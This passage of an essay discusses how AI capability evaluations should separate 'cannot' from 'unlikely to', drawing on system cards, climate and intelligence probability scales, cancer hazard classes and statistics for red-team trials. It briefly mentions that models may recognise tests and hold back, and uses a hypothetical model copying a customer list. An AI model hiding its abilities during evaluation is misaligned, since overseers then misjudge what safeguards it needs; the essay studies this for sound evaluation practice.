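| How well certain bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations appear as a virus and its bacterial host evolve (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

OpenAI concluded that Astra "does not need to be treated as Critical" because no score passed its threshold. This conclusion is about what the company's policy requires, not what the model is unable to do. The narrower wording is appropriate because OpenAI describes its evaluations as "a lower bound on potential capabilities". The thresholds are also uncertain. OpenAI says they are difficult to set, and it based most of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

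Anthropic and OpenAI both used a test of virus shells from Dyno Therapeutics, but they set different standards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 no training examples and set the benchmark at the score of an existing protein program, which the model beat. OpenAI gave Astra 5,000 examples and set the threshold at about twice the same program's score. Astra beat the program comfortably but missed the threshold. The scores are not comparable, because the companies used different scales and gave the models different information. But a reader who saw only "exceeds the benchmark" in one card and "below this threshold" in the other might think that the models differ greatly in this skill.

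### The cards of November 2026

A finding that a model does not reach a threshold applies only to that model. In September, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra did not reach its High level for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. Eleven weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra does reach that level, while the related model GPT-6.2 Sol does not. The September finding was still correct for GPT-6 Astra, but the broader claim that "OpenAI's models cannot do this" would have been out of date by November.

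OpenAI again placed both models at Critical for cybersecurity and at High for biology. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubts that they deserve a Critical rating for biology but is "not so confident that they don't". One reason for concern is that the models may recognise tests and hold back. Mowshowitz's wording makes clear who is uncertain, unlike "does not reach the threshold".

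Anthropic's threshold for automated research is more sharply disputed. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress. Anthropic concluded that the threshold did not apply to Mythos 5.1, mainly because in the company's daily use the model "does not seem close" to replacing its researchers. Anthropic no longer relies much on automated tests for this, because recent models have exceeded the best human scores on many of them.

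Anthropic announced the next model on 9 November in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and credited it with solving two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) titled a section "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". Autonomy Threat Model 2 is Anthropic's name for the risk from automated research. The successes are evidence of ability, but none shows that the model could replace a whole research staff. The disagreement is partly about how demanding the threshold is, and better wording wouldn't resolve that.

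### Who has to prove what

"We cannot rule out the ability" and "nobody has shown the ability" can both be true of the same model. Suppose evaluators have a credence of 0.2 that a model can break into a bank's payment system. If ruling out an ability requires a credence below 0.02, and showing it requires one above 0.95, they have done neither. Both statements would be true at any credence from 0.02 to 0.95, so readers learn little from them about how probable the ability is.

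They can still lead to opposite decisions. This model would need safeguards under a policy that requires them unless evaluators have ruled out the ability, but not under one that requires them only once somebody has demonstrated it.

Which policy is better depends on the costs. Let c be the credence that the model has the ability, L the expected loss if an able model goes without safeguards, and K the cost of the safeguards. If the safeguards would prevent the loss, they are worth having when

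c × L > K, or equivalently c > K/L.

If the loss is 50 times the cost of the safeguards, the safeguards are worth having at any credence above 0.02, so a developer should act on a finding of "cannot rule out". If the loss is only twice the cost, as it might be when the worst outcome is an AI assistant miscounting a shop's stock, the credence has to exceed 0.5, and waiting for strong evidence makes more sense.

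The first policy requires the developer to show that the model lacks the ability, while the second places the burden of proof on whoever wants the safeguards, such as a regulator or an outside researcher. They often cannot meet it because the developer has the evidence. For example, one of Anthropic's reasons for its finding on automated research is that "we do not observe" a sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. Many of the internal measures behind this are sensitive, and the company removed them from the public version of its risk report, so an outsider who suspected an acceleration could not check them.

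In most of these cases, the developers accepted the burden of proof. Anthropic did so with Opus 4 and CB-1, and OpenAI did so with Astra's biology rating and, in August, its cybersecurity rating. Anthropic's finding on manipulation is different. In a test of the ability to run influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range associated with the company's second threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result "inconclusive" because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets.

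Those are good reasons to doubt that the model can manipulate real people, and "inconclusive" describes the evidence accurately. But they are equally good reasons to say the ability cannot be ruled out. If Anthropic had applied the standard it used for CB-1, it would have treated the model as having crossed the threshold until better tests showed otherwise.

Developers can reasonably object to always carrying the burden of proof, because they may be unable to meet it. More failed attempts can't make up for doubts about elicitation. Evaluators who start at even odds that a model has an ability could get their credence below 0.02 only if they were about 98% sure that their elicitation does not hide it. Anthropic says that getting the most scientific help from a model is a "challenging and error-prone process", even for experts. "Cannot rule out" may therefore soon be true of every leading model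 and every serious threshold, in which case it would no longer distinguish one model from another. This is the best argument for Anthropic's practice of applying the safeguards and spending less time on whether a model has reached the threshold.

A developer can truthfully say that it "cannot rule out" a capability in a model that nobody has tested. OpenAI's August announcement was informative because the company had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High and not at Critical, and said that new results had changed its view. The weight of a "has not been shown" claim also depends on the testing behind it. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic writes that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak", meaning a very serious way of getting around the model's safeguards. This is more reassuring if many people looked for a long time.

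The burden of proof also affects how much reason a developer has to gather more evidence. If a model needs safeguards until the developer rules out an ability, the developer benefits from running a better test, since a convincing negative result would let it relax the safeguards. If a model needs safeguards only once somebody has shown the ability, the developer has less reason to replace a test that has become too easy. To settle the question about manipulation, someone would have to measure the model's effect on real people, which is slower and more expensive than testing it on simulated ones.

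## How readers understand such wording, and what other fields do

Even carefully chosen wording, such as "unlikely" or "may cross", works only if readers understand it as the developer intended. Psychologists have measured how often this happens, mostly using examples about batteries, the climate and wars. US intelligence agencies, climate scientists and cancer researchers have each tried to prevent misunderstandings with rules that separate kinds of claim.

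### What "can" and "unlikely" suggest

In *Can > Will*, the psychologists Teigen and Filkuková (2013) showed people distributions of outcomes, such as a brand of laptop battery lasting from 1.5 to 3.5 hours, and asked them to complete sentences containing "will" or "can". People typically wrote that the battery will last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but can last 3.5. They used "can" for the maximum whether the outcome was good or bad, and often added "up to". But people who read a sentence with "can" took the outcome to be probable, even though speakers mostly use the word for extreme and therefore rare outcomes.

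The same person may use such words in one way and understand them in another. *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023) describes an earlier study in which participants saw a distribution of sea-level forecasts and chose a rise of 45 cm, which made up 10% of the distribution, as an example of what was "possible". Later they estimated that this rise had a 50% chance of happening. *It can become 5 °C warmer* (Teigen, Filkukova and Hohle, 2018) reports the same pattern in five experiments on climate forecasts, in Norwegian and English, and for "could" and "may" as well as "can".

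If a model finds a planted flaw in 3 attempts out of 100, an evaluator can truthfully write that it "can" find the flaw. These experiments suggest that many readers will think it usually does. None of them tested claims about an AI model's skills, but "the battery can last 3.5 hours" is similarly a claim about what something is capable of. Readers may overestimate harmful abilities in particular. In Filkukova and Teigen's experiments on cosmetics and drugs, reported in *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits*, people judged side effects that "can" happen to be more common than the intended benefits.

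"Unlikely" causes the opposite problem. People usually take it to mean a probability of 10% to 40%. But when researchers asked people to complete a sentence about what was unlikely to happen, participants chose values beyond any that had occurred. An evaluator who has watched a model fail every time might therefore write that it is "unlikely to succeed", and a reader might think it succeeds a quarter of the time.

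These effects depend on the word. Juanchich and colleagues let 114 British residents choose both the probability word and the outcome, and only about 15% of their sentences mentioned an extreme outcome. Most people predicted the most common outcome, though they still overestimated its probability. In later experiments, people rated predictions of the most common outcome as more useful and predictions of extreme outcomes as more interesting. Journalists are therefore more likely to repeat that a model "can" break into a network than to report how often it succeeded.

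Two phrases can also express the same probability but draw attention to different outcomes, which Teigen (2025) calls directionality. "A chance" makes people think of the event happening, and "a doubt" of it not happening. An evaluator with a credence of 0.2 could write "there is a chance that the model can do this" or "it is doubtful that the model can do this", and the first sounds more alarming. "Cannot be ruled out" and "has not been shown" probably differ in the same way.

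### Printing the numbers beside the words

Much of the evidence on probability words concerns the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that assesses climate research. The IPCC assigns a range of probabilities to each of its probability terms. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers to read 13 sentences from an IPCC report and estimate the probability that the report's authors had in mind. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also open the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw a numerical range beside each term. The table below combines the first two groups because neither had numbers in the sentences.

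| Term | Range the IPCC intends | Median estimate without numbers in the sentence | Median estimate with numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |

Without numbers, the median estimate was the same for "very unlikely" and "unlikely". A quarter of the volunteers thought "very likely" meant less than 70%. Printing the numbers modestly reduced the share of estimates outside the intended range, from 53% to 41%. Even with the numbers, the typical volunteer put "very unlikely" well above 10%. The researchers created some sentences by rewording positive ones, which produced confusing double negatives such as "very unlikely that hot extremes [...] will not continue". But they found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same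 term, so the double negatives probably explain little of the error.

Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the study in 24 countries and 17 languages (*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*). *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) says that it produced almost 11,000 valid responses and that in every sample the public's estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers raised the share of estimates in the intended range from 27% to 40%. The other participants could click a link to the definitions, but did so only about one time in eight.

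Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested the terms that US intelligence agencies use on 924 members of the public. They measured how much each person's range for a term overlapped with the official one. The average overlap was 66% when the numbers appeared in brackets after the term and 32% when people saw only the words. Giving the numbers in a linked table, or in a box that appeared when people pointed at the term, helped little. The measure gives low scores to narrow ranges, so someone who takes "unlikely" (officially 20% to 45%) to mean 30% to 35% scores only 20%. The difference between formats is therefore more informative than the scores. People were least consistent with the official ranges for "unlikely", followed by "very unlikely", which are the words evaluators use to reassure readers.

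An organisation could instead define these words the way people already use them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) built such scales in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. About 40% of estimates from Australian and British participants fell in the right range under their definitions, compared with 26% under the IPCC's. But to match ordinary usage, "very unlikely" has to cover a wider range of probabilities. That makes it less useful in a safety evaluation, where the difference between a 1% and a 10% chance may determine which safeguards a model needs.

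Evaluators can easily copy the bracketed percentages, but these don't fix every ambiguity. Budescu and colleagues point out that readers may disagree about "a large abrupt transition" in ocean currents because they have different ideas of what counts as large and abrupt. Similarly, "very unlikely (below 10%) to give a novice significant help" stays vague until the evaluators define "significant help". Readers also need to know whether the percentage is the model's success rate or the evaluators' credence.

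### Likelihood and confidence in US intelligence reports

US intelligence agencies have a rule that separates how likely an event is from how good the analysts' evidence is. A 2024 paper from the National Intelligence University, based on information up to April 2019, explains how the rule came about. In October 2002, the agencies published an assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes that used confidence levels without explaining them. The assessment was wrong, and the United States invaded Iraq the next year. In 2004, Congress told the agencies to express uncertainty properly, but their first directive on this, in 2007, did not define confidence levels. Officials who read the reports were confused when likelihood and confidence appeared in the same sentence.

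The current version of Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), therefore bans that combination. ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies. The directive has a scale for likelihood with seven bands. Confidence may depend on the quality and quantity of the sources, the logic of the argument and the analysts' understanding of the topic. The likelihood scale differs from the IPCC's:

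| US intelligence term | Range | IPCC term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | below 1% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | below 10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | below 33% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | above 66% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | above 90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | above 99% |

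An event with a 15% chance is "very unlikely" to an intelligence analyst but only "unlikely" to a climate scientist. If an evaluation report uses such words without numbers, readers have to guess which scale applies, if any. The intelligence scale also starts at 1%, so it has no term for an event that a proof rules out, or for a probability of one in a thousand, which could still matter for a catastrophic ability.

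In an example from the National Intelligence University paper, an analyst follows the rule by writing that one imaginary country "probably will invade" another, then starting a new sentence with "We have moderate confidence in this judgment, because". An evaluator could write, "It is very unlikely (5–20%) that the model can copy the customer list within two hours. We have moderate confidence in this estimate, because we tried only one set of tools." The rule has given analysts a common vocabulary and a standard place to explain the basis for an estimate.

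Intelligence agencies' system of confidence terms has not ended the confusion. Agencies were still issuing new guidance in December 2018, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" confidence by default. Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, tested how readers interpret the terms in two experiments, with 481 and 624 participants, including 41 intelligence analysts. Lower confidence should widen the range around an estimate, but the terms changed the estimate itself more than the width of the range. Both analysts and laypeople made this mistake, so training in the agencies' system did not prevent it.

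Likelihood and confidence are not independent. The university's paper calls it nonsensical to say that an invasion will "almost certainly" happen and then express low confidence, because poor evidence can't justify near-certainty. It makes no more sense for an evaluator to put the chance that a model has an ability at 2% and then express low confidence in the elicitation, because failed attempts alone can't justify such a low figure if the elicitation may well have hidden the ability. The evaluator therefore has to account for doubts about elicitation in the probability as well as in the statement of confidence.

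"Confidence" also has several meanings. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) distinguish the reliability of the evidence, the range of opinions that reasonable people could hold, and how much an estimate would change with new information. In one experiment, each of these affected national security professionals' views of a decision differently. In another, inexperienced forecasters could consistently tell them apart. This suggests that the confusion comes partly from using one word for all three. The third meaning is the most useful to an evaluator. If another week of elicitation might raise a credence from 0.1 to 0.5, a manager has a good reason to delay the release by a week, but there is little point in waiting if the credence would hardly change.

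Explaining why confidence is low may help readers more than naming a confidence level. Duke (2023), in *Probability and confidence*, found that numerical ranges improved people's understanding of probability terms but not of confidence levels. In a further experiment with 510 people, those who were told where the analyst's uncertainty came from made decisions about whether to approve a military operation that better matched the confidence level.

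Evaluators could also copy two lesser-known parts of the directive. ODNI tells analysts to name, where appropriate, the signs that would change their judgement, and to explain how that judgement differs from earlier ones. If developers did the same, someone comparing two system cards could tell whether a new risk rating reflects a change in the model or only in the evaluators' uncertainty.

### The climate panel's two scales

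The IPCC also grades both likelihood and confidence, but its authors often put the two in one sentence, saying for example that something is "very unlikely (medium confidence)". Directive 203 would forbid this. The IPCC's confidence scale has five levels, from "very low" to "very high". *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) explains that IPCC authors are supposed to choose a level based on how robust the evidence is and how far scientists agree.

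With this system, authors don't have to invent a probability. Under the IPCC's guidance, they describe only the evidence and the level of agreement when scientists poorly understand a process. Evaluators could do the same when a finding depends on a few experts who disagree, as the three chemistry experts did about Claude Mythos 5.1. "Limited evidence, low agreement" describes such a finding better than a percentage would.

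The system works less well when authors use both scales. Under the guidance, authors should state how likely an event is only when confidence is "high" or "very high", so "very unlikely (medium confidence)" departs from it. In interviews, some IPCC authors considered the two scales interchangeable, while others treated confidence as a separate judgement about the quality of a likelihood estimate.

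Kause and colleagues surveyed IPCC authors in 2018 and asked what range of probabilities each combination of terms conveyed:

| Combination | Share of authors' ranges that fell within the official range |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

The guidance defines "likely" as above 66% whatever the confidence level. But when "likely" came with "medium confidence", the authors gave wider ranges that were closer to 50%. So the reports' own authors read the terms partly as the public does. Many authors skipped questions, so these percentages may not represent all of them.

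Philosophers have criticised the system for leaving the relation between the scales unclear. Kause and colleagues cite Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill, who suggest that a wider range should go with higher confidence, because it is more likely to contain the true value. The surveyed authors did the opposite and gave wider ranges when confidence was lower. Both can make sense, because an author can be more confident in a wider range given the same evidence, but needs a wider range to be equally confident when the evidence is weaker. Readers can't tell from the terms "likely" and "medium confidence" which of these the author has done.

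An evaluator can avoid this problem by stating how confident they are that the success rate falls within a specific range. If a model fails 100 independent attempts, the evaluator can be very confident that its success rate is below 10%, because a model with a higher rate would be extremely unlikely to fail every time. The evaluator can be less confident that the rate is below 3%. The test gives almost no reason to think the rate is below 0.1%, because a model with exactly that rate would fail all 100 attempts about 90% of the time. A report can include all three statements, since they rest on the same failures.

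Another criticism, from Dethier's *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (2023), is that the terms on the likelihood scale fit neither of the two standard interpretations of probability. Frequentists define a probability as how often something would happen over many repetitions, while Bayesians define it as a degree of belief. The IPCC uses both kinds of statistics to calculate its likelihoods, so Dethier concludes that the terms express only how compatible the evidence is with a hypothesis according to some method.

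Evaluators who adopted a single likelihood scale would have the same problem. A 95% upper bound on a success rate is a frequentist result, while a credence calculated with Bayes' theorem is a degree of belief. If a report used "very unlikely" for both, readers could not tell which kind of number the phrase described.

### Evidence that something can cause cancer

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), separates "can" from "how likely" more strictly than either of the other systems. It classifies hazards, meaning things that are capable of causing cancer under some circumstances. It does not estimate risk, which is the probability that people will get cancer at the doses they actually encounter. Its groups show how strong the evidence for a hazard is:

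| Group | Classification |
|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic to humans |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic to humans |
| 3 | Not classifiable |

In the terms used for AI models, "can cause cancer" is a claim about ability, and "probably" or "possibly" describes how well the evidence supports it. Neither word describes how often the substance causes cancer. A weak carcinogen that scientists have studied thoroughly can therefore be in a higher group than a strong one they know little about.

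In October 2015, IARC placed processed meat, such as bacon and ham, in Group 1, which already included tobacco smoking and asbestos. Newspapers around the world reported that processed meat ranked alongside smoking as a cause of cancer. The two did rank together on the strength of the evidence, but the reports were badly misleading about the danger. IARC's experts estimated that eating 50 grams of processed meat a day raises the risk of bowel cancer by about 18%, which would increase a 5% lifetime risk to 5.9%. Smoking makes lung cancer roughly 15 to 30 times as likely. IARC also cited estimates that diets high in processed meat caused about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide, compared with about a million from tobacco.

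IARC had explained the difference between hazard and risk in material published with the announcement, but many people saw only the name of the group in which it had placed processed meat. Within days, the WHO had to clarify that it was not asking people to stop eating processed meat. Separating hazard from risk had allowed the experts to settle whether processed meat can cause cancer without first working out how much of it people eat. But most readers wanted to know how dangerous the amount they ate was, which the classification didn't measure.

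An evaluation report could cause the same misunderstanding. Suppose two models copy a customer list from a test server. One succeeds in 3% of attempts by guessing the password, and the other in 90%. If the evaluators have checked the successes, the evidence that each model can do it is conclusive, so a table grading only the evidence would put both in the top group. The table would need another column for the success rate.

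IARC's experience also shows how rarely scientists can establish that something lacks a harmful ability. In several decades, it placed only one substance, caprolactam, which is used to make nylon, in Group 4, the category for substances that are probably not carcinogenic. It abolished the group in 2019. Substances with inadequate evidence go into Group 3, which does not mean they are safe. AI evaluators could use a similar category for inconclusive tests, so that nobody mistakes them for evidence of inability.

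The WHO handled a later case better. In July 2023, IARC classified the sweetener aspartame as possibly carcinogenic, and a separate expert committee on food additives published its risk assessment the same day. The committee kept the acceptable daily intake at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The WHO said a 70 kg adult would have to drink more than 9 to 14 cans of diet soft drink a day to exceed it, assuming no aspartame from other sources. The announcement kept the classification and the risk assessment separate, but gave readers both at once and expressed the risk in a unit they could picture.

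## Whether reports should separate the claims, and how to write them

Giving readers two answers at once, as the WHO did with aspartame, takes more work than giving them one. A team evaluating an AI model would have to say what the model did and under which conditions, and then how sure the team is of its conclusion. The extra work is worthwhile only if readers lose something when a report combines the two answers.

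### What readers lose

When a report does not separate "cannot" from "unlikely to", readers lose a way to tell what would refute its claim. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, analyses tests in which people or programs try to provoke harmful output from a model. Suppose testers try 520 prompts and get no harmful output. Kaur calculates how far this should shift the odds between two possible rates of harmful output. The odds shift about 14-fold towards the lower rate if the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, but only 1.3-fold if they are 0.1% and 0.05%. The result is almost no evidence on whether the model could produce the harmful output under some other line of questioning.

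Suppose one of the 520 prompts does produce harmful output, and the testers can reproduce it. This refutes the claim that the model cannot produce harmful output. But it also favours a rate of 0.5% over 1%, because a model with a 1% rate should have produced about five harmful outputs. If a report had said only that the model was "unlikely" to produce such output, readers couldn't tell whether this result supported the claim or contradicted it.

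The claims also go out of date at different speeds. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, audited 40 publications from July 2025 to July 2026 that tested AI models. The newest model in each had been available for a median of 281 days, and 35 of the 40 included a family of models that already had a successor. Iacono illustrates the problem with a score of 68% for GPT-4o in September 2024. The score stays true of that model on that date, but the claim "Large language models achieve 68%" may become false with the next release. Iacono expects claims about what AI can or cannot do to go out of date quickly, and findings about people's trust in AI to last longer.

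That ranking is a proposal, not a measurement, but claims within a single report also differ in how long they remain valid. A record of 60 failures never goes out of date. A claim that the model has no network connection holds only until somebody connects it. The evaluators' credence should change as soon as they hear of a better prompt, even if the model is the same.

Managers also need to know which claim they are acting on, as in the earlier customer-list cases. If a shop's assistant can't leak the list because it has no way to send data outside the shop, the manager should make sure that nobody gives it one. If the evaluators only doubt that it could leak the list because they haven't tested it, the manager should pay for a test.

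### Whether one credence would be enough

One argument against separating the claims is that every finding is something the evaluators believe, so a report needs only the probability they assign to the model causing the harm. On this view, the manager could weigh that probability against the cost of safeguards and ignore the rest.

A report needs both a claim about the model, such as "the model cannot copy the list with these tools and 2 million tokens", and a credence in that claim. Readers need the claim so that they have something to check, and the credence so that they know whether the claim comes from a thousand attempts or a hunch.

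Readers also can't reliably update a single overall probability when something changes. Suppose the evaluators put the chance that a thief with access to the model gets the customer list at 0.02. They might have given the model a 0.2 chance of having the skill and the thief a 0.1 chance of getting past its refusals. If someone then publishes a reliable way round the refusals, the overall probability rises to 0.2. But the evaluators might instead have given the model a 0.02 chance of having the skill and assumed that the refusals would stop nobody, in which case the probability stays at 0.02. A manager who has only the overall figure can't tell whether to raise it.

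Jo and Wilson discuss a related view, that evaluations should above all predict real outcomes such as safety incidents. They agree that prediction matters, but argue that evaluators who spell out what they measured can also say what they are and are not predicting.

### False precision and careless readers

The counts of attempts and successes are exact, but a credence can suggest more precision than anyone has, because it depends on a guess about how likely the test is to miss the ability. In the earlier calculation, a guess of 30% left a credence of 0.28 after 20 failures. A guess of 10% would have left 0.17, and a guess of 50% would have left 0.36. Evaluators should therefore give a range, such as 0.15 to 0.35, and state the guess behind it.

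Writing "unlikely" instead of a numerical probability makes the finding no less arbitrary, because each reader then has to choose a number, and readers of climate reports chose very different ones. If the evaluators can't defend even a range, they can describe the evidence and give no probability, as climate scientists do for processes they poorly understand.

The objection that readers may ignore the distinction is harder to answer. Many people learned only that processed meat was in the same group as tobacco, and printing numbers beside probability words prevented only some misreadings. Nobody seems to have tested whether managers make better decisions when a system card separates the claims. Iacono similarly admits that nobody has yet checked whether the paper's reporting framework improves decisions.

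Evaluators can reduce the problem by putting the test conditions in the sentence that people are most likely to copy, rather than in an appendix. Some readers also have good reason to read closely, such as the reviewer of a draft or a colleague who has to repeat the test a year later. Writing down the conditions also helps the evaluators, who may notice, for example, that the token limit was too low.

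### When a bare "cannot" is harmless

A bare "cannot" does no harm among colleagues who know the set-up, such as two evaluators who have watched a model fail all morning and agree that "it can't do the last step". Jo and Wilson consider a similar defence of benchmarks as quick engineering tools whose users can tolerate some vagueness about what a score means. They reply that evaluators can state their assumptions and still work fast, and that doing so prevents misreadings when somebody uses the results outside their original setting.

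People often use results that way. In Gringras and Salahshoor's audit, the estimated odds that an abstract drew conclusions about AI in general rose by 23% with each year of publication. Reading the full text often doesn't help, because only 36 of the 3,052 papers they could check disclosed every setting that applied to the model tested.

The most important details are the exact model version, the scope of the claim and whether reasoning was on. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that these fit in two sentences, or about 500 characters. Since so little text is needed, evaluators should separate "cannot" from "unlikely to" in any finding that an outsider may quote or that a decision depends on. They don't need to do this in their own working notes.

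### Before the test

Much of the wording depends on decisions evaluators should make before running anything, starting with the task and what counts as success. Carro and colleagues warn against confusing the criterion for success with the metric used to measure it. In the customer-list test, the criterion might be that the thief ends up with a usable list, while the metric is whether a file of the right size appears in a certain folder. A corrupted file would satisfy the metric but not the criterion, so the report should state both.

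Evaluators also have to decide what each possible result would show. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state which scores would indicate that a model has an ability, which would indicate that it lacks it, and whether they chose these ranges in advance. In the sample text, a developer registers beforehand that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test would be strong evidence against expert skill at solving laboratory problems. Science undergraduates score 60%, and the test is probably much easier than real laboratory work. A higher score would be only minor evidence of that skill. So an easy test can provide strong evidence against an ability without being able to establish it. The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could follow it fully and still run a poor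 test.

The report should next give the test conditions, including the exact model version, the dates, the prompts, the tools, the active safeguards and the limits on time and tokens. The effect of a setting can differ greatly between models. On 161 tasks in *Claw-Eval* (2026), raising the reasoning budget from low to high added 23.6 points to Gemini 3.1 Pro's score, while GPT-5.4's score stayed within 3.7 points across three budgets. Jo and Wilson also ask evaluators to say which factors they held fixed and which they varied and averaged over.

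The evaluators can then decide which kind of claim, from impossibility to low credence, the planned test could support. For example, if they always ask the model to copy the list, they can't report how often it would copy it unasked. Without relevant tests, they can only give a credence or say that they don't know.

Kaur's method lets them check in advance whether the planned test is large enough. Suppose a regulator considers the release of an unsafe model 100 times as costly as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe. A result with no harmful output then has to shift the odds 100-fold. To shift the odds by a factor F towards half of a harm rate p, the number of independent clean trials has to be about

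n ≈ 2 × ln(F) / p.

The exact calculation gives 915 trials for a rate of 1% and about 92,000 for a rate of 0.01%. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100 questions. An evaluator with that many attempts should therefore plan to report an upper bound on the rate of the rarer harm, rather than call the model safe in that respect.

### After the test

Evaluators who report attempts and successes can easily count the wrong thing. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model. The card reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Readers can work out the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which matters more to someone who uses the model.

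Testers make the opposite mistake if they send a hundred messages, adapt each one to the last reply, and count a hundred attempts. Kaur counts this as a single attempt. To make a second, independent attempt, the testers would have to start again with a different person or random seed and carry nothing over.

The counts also give the upper bound on the success rate, which has to be higher if the attempts come in similar groups. As a rough correction, Kaur replaces the number of failures, n, with

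n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where m is the number of attempts in each group and ρ is the correlation within groups. Suppose 60 failures come from 12 prompts, with five attempts at each and a correlation of 0.1. They are then worth about 43 independent failures, and the upper bound rises from 4.9% to nearly 7%. For a published figure, Kaur recommends a statistical model of the correlation instead of this shortcut.

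Evaluators then give their credence in the finding, along with their doubt about elicitation. They can replace some of the guesswork with what Kaur calls a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a model already known to have the ability. If the procedure gets that model to succeed only half the time, its failure with a new model is weak evidence that the new model lacks the ability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish the resulting success rates.

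A positive control can still mislead, because the new model may need a different prompt or may recognise the test and hold back. McFadyen and colleagues warn that giving every model the same set-up makes comparisons fairer but does not guarantee that each shows its full ability. They add that success may level off because turns or time are limited, even if the model could have gone further.

The finding should end by stating what would overturn it and when the evaluators will test again. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to name the evidence that would have changed their conclusion, and to forecast how much the model might improve with better tools and prompts over the next three to six months. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a separate template from Jo and Wilson's form, asks for triggers set in advance, such as a change to the model or signs that it has seen the test questions.

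If evaluators keep good records, they don't have to repeat every test when a system changes. *R-BED* (2026) proposes a register that lists a review date for each piece of evidence and the components that evidence depends on. If a shop gives its assistant a new email tool, the evaluators have to retest whether it can send the customer list to an outsider, but they probably don't have to retest whether it can add up the day's sales.

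A promise to test "on an ongoing basis" is too vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's policy 0% for evaluation frequency because of this wording. It recommends basing the frequency on both a fixed period and growth in the computing power used for training.

How soon a finding needs review depends on the field. In AISI's cybersecurity tests with a low token limit, the length of task that the best models can complete doubled every 4.7 months. At that pace, in about nine months a new model would be able to complete tasks four times as long as today's best model can. With a higher token limit, the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper. A finding about what "our models" can do in cybersecurity therefore shouldn't stand for a year without review.

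### Sixty attempts at a customer list

In a hypothetical case, evaluators test whether a model can copy the customer list from a test server, using a command line and up to 2 million tokens per attempt. The developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that succeeds in at least 5% of attempts, so the evaluators use 5% as their standard. They plan 60 attempts because the upper bound on the success rate falls below 5% only after 59 straight failures. They also word the request differently each time to make the attempts more independent.

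In October 2026, the model tries 60 times and fails every time. The upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%, just under the standard. But many runs stopped at the token limit, so in November the evaluators run another 60 attempts with up to 20 million tokens each and change nothing else. The model succeeds twice.

The observed success rate with the larger budget is 3.3%. The 95% upper bound is about 10% and the 95% lower bound about 0.6%, so the evaluators can't say whether the true rate is above or below 5%.

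They also can't conclude from the counts alone that the extra tokens helped. If the budget made no difference, two successes among 120 attempts would both fall in the second batch about a quarter of the time. The logs are better evidence. In both successful runs, the model reached the list only after using more than 6 million tokens, so the October limit would have stopped it.

*Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which studies whether AI agents can turn their abilities into cheap, reusable products, reports an experiment of this kind. The researchers took 21 runs that had stopped at a limit of 5 million tokens and repeated them without the limit. Some agents did much better, but most still fell short. Other agents had delivered poor work without reaching the limit. The limit therefore caused some of the failures, but not all.

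In the invented case, the November test affects the sentences in the October draft differently:

| Sentence in the October draft | After the November test |
|---|---|
| "The model failed all 60 attempts with up to 2 million tokens each." | Stands |
| "With 2 million tokens, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 4.9%." | Stands |
| "With 2 million tokens, it falls short of the 5% standard." | Stands, and is as uncertain as before |
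| "The model cannot copy the list." | False, unless the reader knows about the token limit |
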